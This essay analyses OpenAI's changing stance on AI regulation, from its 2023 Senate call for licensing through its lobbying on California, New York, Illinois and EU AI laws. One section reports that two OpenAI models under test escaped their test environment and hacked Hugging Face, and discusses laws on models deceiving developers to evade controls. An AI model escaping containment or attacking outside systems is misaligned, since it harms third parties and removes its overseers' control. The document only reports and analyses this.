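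Cantwell asked the witnesses whether NIST needed to set AI standards. Three of the four, including Smith, said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." In *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, Goldman (2025) observed a "notable absence" of references to AI safety in Altman's testimony. Altman discussed safety when senators raised it, but he no longer gave it as his reason for coming to Congress.

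### The attempt to bar state laws

Cruz ended the hearing by asking whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI laws, or some form of federal preemption. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that "one federal approach focused on light touch" sounded great. Earlier, he had told Senator Cynthia Lummis that a patchwork of state rules would be "quite bad" and that he could hardly imagine OpenAI working out how to comply with 50 different sets.

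Two weeks later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On the podcast *Hard Fork* that June, Altman repeated his objection to a patchwork of state laws but said that some adaptive regulation of the gravest risks would be good. The moratorium would have prevented that patchwork, but it set no federal rules to replace the state ones, even for the gravest risks. Senators tried to save it by shortening it and linking it to broadband funding, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill.

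Like OpenAI, Google asked in its submission to the Action Plan for preemption of state rules on frontier AI, which it called a "chaotic patchwork," according to TechTarget.

On 11 December 2025 Trump tried again with an executive order. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous, and called for a federal law to preempt them. The order had the same aim as OpenAI's March submission but used a different method. Lehane had acknowledged in a footnote that preempting state laws "will require an act of Congress". The state laws would remain in force until Congress preempted them or a court struck them down.

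### Why did the position change?

Competition with China was the reason Lehane developed most. He wrote that state laws were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, and that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had shown that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. A rule that delays only American models does help their foreign rivals. But Altman had already told Welch in 2023 that an agency might let China overtake the United States, and he had still wanted one. When Cruz asked him in 2025 how big a deal DeepSeek was, he replied, "Not a huge deal." China was still a serious competitor in 2026, yet by then OpenAI was calling for mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

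Experience with testing would be a better reason if Altman had described that experience. He said he had learned more about "how the government works" and "how the world works", but he didn't name a test that had proved unreliable or a review that had gone badly. In fact, he told Cruz that the industry was quickly working out the right protocols and standards. Better standards would make a licence easier to administer.

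Altman deserves some credit for telling Anderson directly that he no longer favoured the agency, and there were respectable reasons to change his mind, such as the delays in Europe. But he did not explain why the original case for a licence had stopped applying. He had told Hirono in 2023 that licensing was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, and in March 2025 Lehane wrote that American companies were approaching it. The conditions set by Anderljung and colleagues also supported a licence, because models had become more capable and Trump had just repealed the milder federal rule.

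The change of administration best explains the timing. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" at a summit in Paris, and Lehane found the Trump team "incredibly accessible", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. Microsoft also changed its position. Smith, who had asked senators to require licences in 2023, told Cruz in 2025 that "pre-approval requirements" would really slow innovation. Political change is a likelier cause than both companies separately learning something new about AI safety, since both reversed themselves on the same question before a new chairman. thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* offers a similar guess, that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes".

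The federal record does not fully fit critics' harsher reading, that OpenAI supported a licence only while no law was near. If the prospect of a law had turned Altman against licensing, he should have opposed it in the autumn of 2023, when Blumenthal and Hawley were trying to write one. Instead, he called prior approval disastrous at a later hearing, when it had almost no chance of passing. Schatz, a Democrat, said at that hearing that he didn't think anybody on the committee was proposing European-style approval.

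A better-fitting version of the criticism is that neither of Altman's positions did much to hurt OpenAI's standing with the people in charge at the time. He supported licences before senators who wanted to regulate AI, and opposed prior approval before a chairman who wanted to deregulate it. This is weak evidence of insincerity, since companies often adjust their requests to what a government will accept, but it also makes his 2023 testimony weak evidence of sincerity. Congress never brought a binding bill close enough to passage to test which of its commitments OpenAI would keep, but state legislatures did, starting with California's SB 1047 in 2024.

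## How did OpenAI treat state bills that would have bound it?

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. OpenAI opposed it. It then lobbied to soften the laws that followed in California and New York, and praised both after the governors signed them. In 2026 it endorsed a stricter Illinois bill before legislators passed it.

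### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned another developer's covered model took on the same duties only if it spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. From 2027 a state agency could revise the compute threshold, but the $100 million minimum would stay and rise with inflation. A minimum cost keeps smaller developers exempt as training gets cheaper, which a fixed capability threshold would not do.

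The duties came in three stages:

- **Before training**, a developer had to protect the model from theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety plan. It had to publish the plan, with trade secrets removed.
- **Before release**, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
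- **Afterwards**, it had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, have a senior officer sign a statement of compliance, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. The maximum penalty for a first violation was therefore at least $10 million for any covered model.

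The oversight body shrank as the bill advanced. California's Senate Judiciary Committee described an early draft that included a Frontier Model Division, which would issue guidance to developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later proposed putting the Division under a new Board of Frontier Models. The final text kept only the board, whose nine members would include experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The board would approve state regulations, including changes to the compute threshold, but it could not license a model or block its release.

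### How it compared with Altman's plan

SB 1047 was milder than Altman's plan of May 2023 on all three of its points:

1. Altman wanted an agency that could grant a licence and take it away. Under SB 1047 a developer decided for itself whether its model was safe enough to release. If the attorney general disagreed, the state had to persuade a court.
2. Altman wanted a set of safety standards, including specific tests that a model had to pass. SB 1047 left each developer to choose its own tests, though it had to record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.
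3. Altman wanted independent experts to report whether a model met the standards. SB 1047 required a yearly audit of whether the developer had followed the law and its own plan, which is easier to pass than an audit of the model itself.

Another provision of SB 1047 resembled one of OpenAI's own ideas. In June 2023 the company had suggested licensing suppliers of computing power. The bill would instead have required data-centre operators to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut off the machines those customers were using.

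The bill also left existing models alone, as Altman had wanted. It used the compute threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order, and GPT-4 probably fell below that threshold.

### OpenAI's letter and the replies

On 21 August 2024, a week before the final votes, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter of opposition signed by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon supported the bill's goal of safe development, but argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. He wrote that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with weapons risks, and that states competing with them for scarce specialists would weaken everyone's efforts. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

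The point about expertise is fair, because a state attorney general's office is poorly placed to judge whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. But SB 1047 mostly required developers to do the testing, and it required them to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. Congress could also have replaced it at any time by passing a law that preempted it.

Senator Scott Wiener answered the same day. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), a release from his office, said that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision. That was slightly unfair, since Kwon had objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a state board. But Kwon had not called any of the developers' duties unworkable or too expensive. Wiener also dismissed the warning about companies leaving California as a "tired argument", Fortune (2024) reported, because the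 bill would apply to anyone offering services to Californians, wherever they were based.

Two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), were harsher in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*. They wrote that they had resigned after losing trust in the company's approach to safety. They argued that OpenAI had already promised the White House, and governments meeting in Seoul, most of what the bill required. The main difference, they said, was that the bill would make developers show that they were keeping those promises. They also recalled Altman's testimony and wrote, "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it."

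Saunders and Kokotajlo had fallen out with OpenAI and were not neutral, but their comparison with Anthropic doesn't depend on their opinion of OpenAI. Anthropic had raised specific concerns about SB 1047, asked for changes, and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance. Kwon's letter proposed no amendments, so a legislator who wanted OpenAI's support could have won it only by dropping the bill and leaving the issue to Congress.

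OpenAI's lobbyists urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, as did eight members of Congress. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". The state Senate nevertheless passed it by 29 votes to 9, according to Wiener's office, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it set strict standards by a model's size, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. His stated reason differed from that of OpenAI's lobbyists, and was closer to IBM's 2023 argument for regulating uses of AI than to Kwon's argument for leaving the matter to Washington.

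### Opposing a bill that spared small developers

In 2023, critics expected OpenAI to want rules that it could afford to follow but smaller rivals could not. SB 1047 would have done little to hold back startups, because it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and hardly any startups could spend that much. OpenAI's opposition to the bill therefore doesn't suggest that it was trying to shut them out.

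SB 1047 might still have helped OpenAI against a large rival, Meta, which gave away the weights of its models. Under the bill, a developer remained partly responsible for copies that others had cheaply modified. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so the bill did not ban open-weight models, but it was harder on Meta than on a company that kept its weights private. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to raise rivals' costs, it would have had a reason to support the bill, or at least to stay quiet.

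OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 fits better with the idea that it had supported regulation while regulation placed no burden on it, although a sincere supporter could also have opposed the bill because he wanted Congress to act instead. The federal efforts that Kwon cited were mainly voluntary commitments, Biden's order and bills to fund research or support the AI Safety Institute. None would have stopped a developer from releasing a dangerous model. In March 2025 OpenAI asked Washington for a voluntary testing scheme that would also free participants from state rules like SB 1047. So OpenAI did prefer federal rules, but at least during that period it did not want them to be as strict as the state rules.

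### SB 53: a lighter law in California

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their June 2025 report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the bill's approach "very light-touch". The bill mainly requires companies to disclose what they do about risk, without setting a standard for how well they must do it.

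Most of its duties fall on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report the results of their risk assessments when they release a model. Every three months or so, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. Developers that meet only the compute threshold must publish a simpler report. Both groups must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks get legal protection.

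In August 2025, while legislators were still working on the bill, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to have California treat developers as compliant if they had signed either the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, the successor to the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI would already have qualified, because it had an agreement with CAISI, and it had announced that it would sign the European code.

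There is a good case for letting a company file one report instead of three, but Lehane's test required only that the company had signed, whether or not it was keeping its commitments, and the agreement with CAISI was voluntary. He also asked California to exempt smaller developers from requirements that "larger companies are in a better position to bear", although SB 53 already spared most of them. This is more consistent with wanting light rules for everyone than with wanting heavy rules for competitors.

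Legislators weakened the bill before the final vote. The Assembly committee listed the changes and attributed them to "opposition concerns", without saying whose. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company above the new threshold. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that had caused harm.

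Accounts differ on how strongly OpenAI opposed SB 53. GovTech counts it among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents. The committee's summary lists trade groups as opponents but not OpenAI, and Fortune (2025) says only that the company did not endorse the bill. These accounts are compatible if OpenAI lobbied against the bill's duties without formally registering as an opponent. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. OpenAI then said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government".

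### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version, much like SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and takes effect in 2027.

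Nathan Calvin of Encode AI says OpenAI watered down RAISE by pressing Hochul to copy California. Encode AI is a safety group that sponsored SB 53, and OpenAI subpoenaed it over its work on that bill. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reports Calvin's complaint and an account from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, that partly supports it. Lehane said the company had been particularly successful at shaping the California and New York laws through the states' governors, whom he called "incredibly important". Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one group had engineered the governor's decisions.

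Two months after Hochul signed RAISE, *AI raises the stakes for national security* (Lehane, 2026) called RAISE and SB 53 landmark laws and praised them for moving towards a single national standard. In 2024 OpenAI had argued that this standard should come from federal policies rather than state ones.

### Illinois and mandatory audits

OpenAI acted differently in Illinois, where it endorsed SB 315 in the spring of 2026, while the legislature was still considering it. The bill, sponsored in the state House by Representative Daniel Didech, combined the reporting duties of the California and New York laws with mandatory outside audits. It had become law by September. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the California law, described the Illinois law as the first in the country to require third-party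 safety auditors.

Calvin told Politico he would have expected OpenAI to push for a copy of the other states' laws "without audits". He called its earlier lobbying "reactive and haphazard" and said Illinois looked more like a deliberate reset. His opinion deserves some weight because he had spent two years fighting OpenAI on these bills. California legislators had recently dropped an audit requirement that would not have begun until 2030, so OpenAI had a precedent for asking Illinois to do the same.

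An audit also requires a company to give the auditor access to staff and confidential records, and the auditor may report that the company has broken its own rules. The expense of an audit would matter little to OpenAI or its largest rivals, so it would give none of them much advantage over the others, but a bad report could embarrass any of them.

According to news reports that year, OpenAI also backed a separate Illinois bill to limit developers' liability. The policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June omits that bill and names only SB 315 among Illinois measures, though OpenAI says the agenda is not exhaustive. If the reports are right, the company wanted more scrutiny before an accident but also less exposure to lawsuits afterward. The two requests are compatible, but together they are a weaker concession than the audits alone. In 2023 Altman had warned senators that lax liability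 rules could let a company profit at society's expense.

### Reverse federalism

Lehane calls OpenAI's approach to state laws "reverse federalism". A few large states pass similar laws, which become the national standard in practice because the leading developers do business in all of those states. Congress can later write that standard into federal law, and OpenAI would then support preempting state laws on the same risks.

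Lehane told Politico that he had modelled the plan on the technology industry's campaign over data privacy. Lobbyists helped pass near-identical privacy laws in many states while Congress failed to pass one. Privacy advocates generally saw those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because they did not let people sue over violations. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time, partly because they would reassure a public that was turning against AI.

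The elements he considers essential appear in Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July:

1. a safety framework with risk assessments that the developer makes public;
2. reports of serious safety incidents;
3. independent audits.

He warned against "policy creep", meaning states adding their own requirements, and said that states should leave highly technical reviews and national security decisions to federal experts. Uniform rules save developers from meeting several versions of the same duty, but they also give whoever shapes the first law a lot of influence over later ones. For example, California's law did not require audits, and if Illinois had copied it, its law would not have required them either.

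The plan came after an attempt in Congress to bar most state AI laws failed in July 2025. Lehane told Politico that California, New York and Illinois were not waiting for Washington, and that the only open question was what kind of rules they would pass. In September 2026, Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that OpenAI had also made three new hires for state policy, with ties to both parties.

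### The request to strengthen SB 53

In late July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the site where developers share open models. OpenAI disclosed the hack. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, California's SB 53 did not require the disclosure.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but not if this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Legislators had narrowed some of these categories in September 2025 to satisfy opponents.

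SB 1047 might have covered the hack. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that the hack did not increase that risk, but it would at least have had to consider the question within 72 hours.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and expose its confidential information. They would also need stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Constantin writes that no other major laboratory had yet called for changes to the law.

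Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought the request might preserve OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors, and might also help the company look responsible after the hack. The second motive is plausible, but the first depends on who would have to comply. Monitoring would be expensive for a small developer, but SB 53 covers only companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and OpenAI had not asked to lower that threshold. OpenAI's own models had just caused the kind of incident it wanted the law to cover, so the new duty would have applied to OpenAI first.

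The proposed definition was still narrow. A model that escaped its test environment without threatening anyone else's confidential information might not meet it. OpenAI also made the request ten days before California's legislative session ended, which left little time to pass an amendment that year.

### The four California bills of September 2026

On 9 September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, endorsed four more California bills, all of which had already passed the legislature:

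- SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organizations that can assess AI systems.
- AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. From January 2029, anyone who is not on it may not carry out the audits the law covers.
- SB 1119 requires makers of companion chatbots to estimate users' ages, assess the risks to children and teenagers, offer parental controls and submit to independent audits.
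- AB 1864 requires companies that make synthetic DNA, and manufacturers of machines that do so, to follow federal screening standards. This would make it harder for someone to turn an AI model's advice into a biological weapon.

"Some of these bills we did not endorse in the past," Lehane wrote, adding that a recent jump in capabilities had made OpenAI reconsider. He did not say which bills. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day OpenAI endorsed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, had opposed both because national and international auditing standards were still developing. Newsom had until 30 September to decide on SB 1119 and AB 1864.

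Of the four bills OpenAI endorsed, only SB 1119 would place new duties directly on a chatbot company like OpenAI. SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate auditors, and AB 1864 regulates makers of DNA.

Senator Steve Padilla, the lead author of SB 1119, had earlier said he was "disgusted" by a ballot initiative from OpenAI on children and chatbots. In his office's *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*, he accused the company of trying to freeze weak protections into the state constitution. By 28 August 2026, however, OpenAI (2026) was writing to Newsom in strong support of SB 1119 and commending Padilla's "tireless work". By then its own youth-safety proposals also included age checks and audits.

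The table lists OpenAI's positions on all eight bills.

| Bill | Who has duties, and what they are | OpenAI before the legislature passed it | OpenAI afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Developers spending over $100 million to train a model: safety plans, audits, no unreasonably risky release | Opposed it | Urged a veto | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Mainly frontier developers with revenue over $500 million: safety frameworks, incident reports | Asked the state to accept other commitments instead | Welcomed it, then asked for a stronger version | Law since January 2026 |
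| RAISE Act, New York | Large frontier developers: duties close to SB 53's | No endorsement | Sought changes from the governor, according to Calvin, then praised the result | Signed December 2025, in force from 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Frontier developers: similar duties plus outside audits | Endorsed it | Named it as a model for other states | Became law in 2026 |
| SB 813, California | Independent assessors: criteria for official designation | No formal endorsement | Endorsed it | Signed 9 September 2026 |
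| AB 1405, California | AI auditors: registration and independence | No formal endorsement | Endorsed it | Signed 9 September 2026 |
| SB 1119, California | Companion chatbot companies: age checks, parental controls, audits | Had its own youth-safety proposals | Endorsed it | With the governor on 9 September 2026 |
| AB 1864, California | DNA synthesis companies: screening | No formal endorsement | Endorsed it | With the governor on 9 September 2026 |

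### Likely passage or growing capabilities?

A cynical explanation of OpenAI's record is that it endorses bills once they are likely to become law anyway. SB 53, RAISE and the four bills of September 2026 fit this explanation well, as does Lehane's remark that the big states were going to regulate no matter what OpenAI did. If a law is coming, a company gets more influence over its details by appearing supportive than by opposing it.

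SB 1047 was close to passing when OpenAI wrote to Wiener, but the governor could still veto it, and OpenAI used its influence to seek a veto. This evidence suggests that OpenAI opposed or tried to soften strict bills while it still had a chance of succeeding, and became supportive once it no longer did.

That explanation fits Illinois less well. Lehane expected SB 315 to pass, so endorsing it carried little risk, but OpenAI could have tried to remove the audits first and apparently did not. In August, it also requested a change to SB 53 that was not about to pass anyway. It has also backed independent audits in a Massachusetts bill that was still under consideration in September.

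Lehane's explanation was that models had become more capable, and that accounts for some of this. Politico linked growing concern in the spring to models that could help with destructive cyberattacks. The Hugging Face hack was new evidence that models could cause trouble before release, and OpenAI responded by asking for a rule to address that risk. More capable models also make DNA screening more urgent. Lehane's statement meets part of the test for an honest change of mind, because he gave a reason and admitted that OpenAI had not always supported the bills.

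But the explanation doesn't account for all of OpenAI's positions. OpenAI welcomed SB 53 in September 2025 and praised RAISE in February 2026, well before the jump that Lehane cited in September 2026. The explanation also has little to do with parental controls. In the same September 2026 statement, Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, but he didn't mention that it had asked Newsom in 2025 to accept other commitments in place of the bill's requirements.

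If greater capabilities were the main reason, one would also expect OpenAI to reconsider the strictest part of SB 1047, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. SB 53 has no such ban, and Politico describes the laws OpenAI favours as having few "regulatory teeth" and little new liability. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* suggests that the company's principle is "which state rules, not whether". It notes that OpenAI had said nothing about a proposal from Florida's attorney general to let the state suspend an AI company's operations. The proposal was only days old, so the silence is weak evidence. But the power to suspend a company resembles the power to revoke its licence, which Altman had accepted in 2023.

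OpenAI most likely accepted state laws because of political pressure, and then accepted more demanding ones because AI had become more capable. There is little sign that growing capabilities had moved it towards binding state rules before 2026. Its support for audits in Illinois is the best evidence that it was responding to more than a change in the bills' odds of passing.

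## What did OpenAI ask for in Europe?

In June 2022, nearly a year before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels. The employees were worried that the AI Act, a law the European Union was negotiating, would treat general-purpose models as "high-risk". OpenAI then lobbied for narrower rules, and in May 2023 Altman said the company might have to leave Europe. It stayed, and in 2025 it signed a code of practice under the Act. By December 2026 the Commission was reportedly preparing to investigate OpenAI.

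### How the Act came to cover general-purpose models

The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. *What does the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Actually Say?* (Villegas Bravo, 2024) describes three tiers: prohibited systems, high-risk systems with compulsory safeguards, and systems with little or no risk. The Commission's original proposal listed the high-risk uses precisely and did not deal with general-purpose models, according to Fortune (2023). *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) traces this approach to a 2020 policy paper whose test was whether both the sector and the intended use involved significant risks. A model that can summarize a novel or screen job applicants has no single sector or intended use. EU governments and members of the European Parliament proposed ways to cover such models in 2022, before ChatGPT's popularity took legislators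 by surprise (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). The final law, adopted in 2024, has separate duties for general-purpose models. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) explains that it also has a narrower category for the most capable ones. A model is presumed to belong in that category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

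### The 2022 white paper

OpenAI's early lobbying became public on 20 June 2023, when TIME published documents it had obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests. The main one was a seven-page white paper from September 2022. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that several changes OpenAI had wanted later appeared in the Act.

OpenAI wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but accepted that people could put the language model, which preceded ChatGPT, to high-risk uses. The label mattered because it brought requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. A high-risk system also had to pass a "conformity assessment", a check that it complied with the law, before going on sale.

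France, which was then chairing the governments' negotiations, had proposed an exemption for developers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions. A developer would lose the exemption if it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI believed it qualified but objected to this condition because a developer could stay exempt by never looking for reasons to expect misuse. It suggested exempting developers that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took "reasonable mitigation measures" against it.

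OpenAI was right about the incentive, but its solution was generous to developers. A company that discovered serious misuse could keep its exemption if it responded reasonably, and the suggested wording did not specify who would judge whether it had. The solution also suited OpenAI, which could review new customers and cut off abusers, unlike the developer of an open-weight model. The white paper doesn't discuss open-weight developers, so OpenAI may not have been thinking of them, but this is the closest the document comes to a rule favouring OpenAI over a rival.

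The table compares OpenAI's main requests with the text that the Parliament approved on 14 June 2023. That text was the Parliament's position for further negotiations with the governments, although Perrigo calls it the final text.

| What OpenAI asked for in 2022 | What TIME found in the Parliament's 2023 text |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models should not be high-risk by default | Earlier wording to that effect had gone, and "foundation models" had a shorter list of duties |
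| Text that could pass as human writing should not make a system high-risk, because labelling rules were enough | The amendment OpenAI opposed was absent |
| Safety updates should not require a new conformity assessment | No matching change reported |
| In education and employment, only uses with a material impact on a person's opportunities should be high-risk | A new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions |

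The last request was fairly modest. OpenAI agreed that a system that decides whom to hire should count as high-risk, but it wanted to exclude tools that help a manager write a job description or draft exam questions for a teacher to edit. It also asked for a way to remove uses from the high-risk list if they had proved safe and a fast way to add newly discovered dangers, so not everything in the white paper would have weakened the Act.

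The request about safety updates is harder to judge. If users find a new way to make a model produce hate speech, nobody benefits from a long wait for the fix. OpenAI proposed letting a developer skip the assessment if it did not reasonably expect the change to harm anyone's health, safety or rights. If harm followed, the developer would have to undo the change and get an assessment before trying again. But the developer would decide which updates counted as safe, and changes to a large model can have effects the developer didn't expect.

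Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summarized the white paper for TIME as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused to have them made a legal minimum. That is a little unfair, because the exemption OpenAI suggested would have been legally conditional on periodic assessments and mitigation. His complaint fits the June 2022 meeting better, since a Commission official who knew about the meeting told TIME that OpenAI's staff had not described what good regulation should look like. OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for the white paper and that the Act had changed a lot since then.

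### What the documents cannot show

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group, told TIME that OpenAI "got what they asked for". Her remark is roughly accurate about the Parliament's text, but it doesn't show that the Parliament acted because OpenAI had asked.

Others made the same argument as OpenAI. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the strictest duties on companies that apply a model to a high-risk use. In October 2022 the US government told the EU that requiring all general-purpose developers to follow the Act's risk-management rules would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). Any of them might have persuaded legislators, or legislators might have decided for themselves that the label was too broad.

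The Parliament's later text, which followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, did not give OpenAI the high-risk label, but it required developers of foundation models to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material. OpenAI's white paper had not asked for these separate duties, although a company spokesperson told TIME that OpenAI supported the new category for foundation models.

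The case that OpenAI influenced the law is strongest on education and employment, where OpenAI supplied draft wording and Leufer said the new exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Proving influence even there would take more evidence, such as an official's note tracing the change to the white paper. By Carpenter's standard for proving capture, TIME found an industry action that could plausibly have shifted the law, but no proof that the action caused the shift or that the shift went against the public interest.

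### The remark about leaving Europe

On 24 May 2023, eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman spoke at University College London during a European tour. He told reporters that OpenAI had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act's wording. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, reported that the criticisms centred on the high-risk category, which might still include ChatGPT and GPT-4. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," Altman said. He added that OpenAI would try, but there were "technical limits to what's possible". SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him slightly differently: "We will try to comply, but if we can't comply we will cease operating."

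European politicians objected. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, defended the Act as a "solid and balanced" framework, according to ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations*. Altman reportedly cancelled a visit to Brussels, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees EU exit an option* (2023). On 26 May he tweeted that OpenAI was "excited to continue to operate here and of course have no plans to leave".

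Taken literally, Altman's two statements don't contradict each other. A company can have no plans to leave and still expect to leave if it cannot obey the law, since its only other option would be to break it. But legislators were still writing the Act, so a warning that ChatGPT might disappear put pressure on them, whether or not Altman meant it to. They had not rewritten the Act in the two days between his statements, so his reassurance suggests that he had not concluded that compliance was impossible.

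Dragoș Tudorache, who was leading the Parliament's work on the Act, assumed that the dispute was about a different proposal, which would make developers disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. He defended it, telling Reuters that he saw no reason "why any company would shy away from transparency". Mukherjee and Coulter noted in Reuters' *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe* that OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training data secret, citing competition and safety. Whatever Altman's main objection was, OpenAI later accepted a version of this duty. Its customer guide, *EU AI Act*, states that the company publishes summaries of the content used to train its general-purpose models, as the Act requires.

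### Was this consistent with asking for a licence?

OpenAI's opposition to the high-risk label in Europe was compatible in one important respect with its call for licensing in Washington, because the label could have covered far more models. It could have applied to every general-purpose model, including GPT-3 and much weaker models from small developers. Altman's licence would have applied only to models more capable than any that existed in May 2023.

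OpenAI also proposed similar treatment for existing models in Europe and the United States. In the white paper, it relied on the Act's labelling rules for AI-generated text and images. Altman told Hirono that labels were suitable for the models of 2023. In London, he said he wanted "something between the traditional European approach and the traditional U.S. approach", which is vague but does not contradict his testimony.

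The two positions are harder to reconcile on who should check the developer's work. Altman had asked the Senate for independent audits, but the white paper described OpenAI's own precautions as "industry-leading" and asked the EU to let developers decide which safety updates could skip a new assessment. In May 2023 Altman also said it might be technically impossible for GPT-4 to meet the Act's requirements. GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-3, so his remark makes it harder for OpenAI to answer that GPT-3 was not the kind of frontier model he had in mind. The Commission's proposal was also less strict than a licence that an official can refuse, because it let developers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most high-risk uses.

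OpenAI might reply that a dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do, while the high-risk rules required a developer to manage risks that depend on how thousands of customers use the model. The US government had argued that general-purpose developers "may have limited visibility" of those uses. That argument is good for developers of open-weight models, who may never learn who downloaded their models, but weaker for OpenAI, which told the EU that it monitored and audited the applications customers built on its models.

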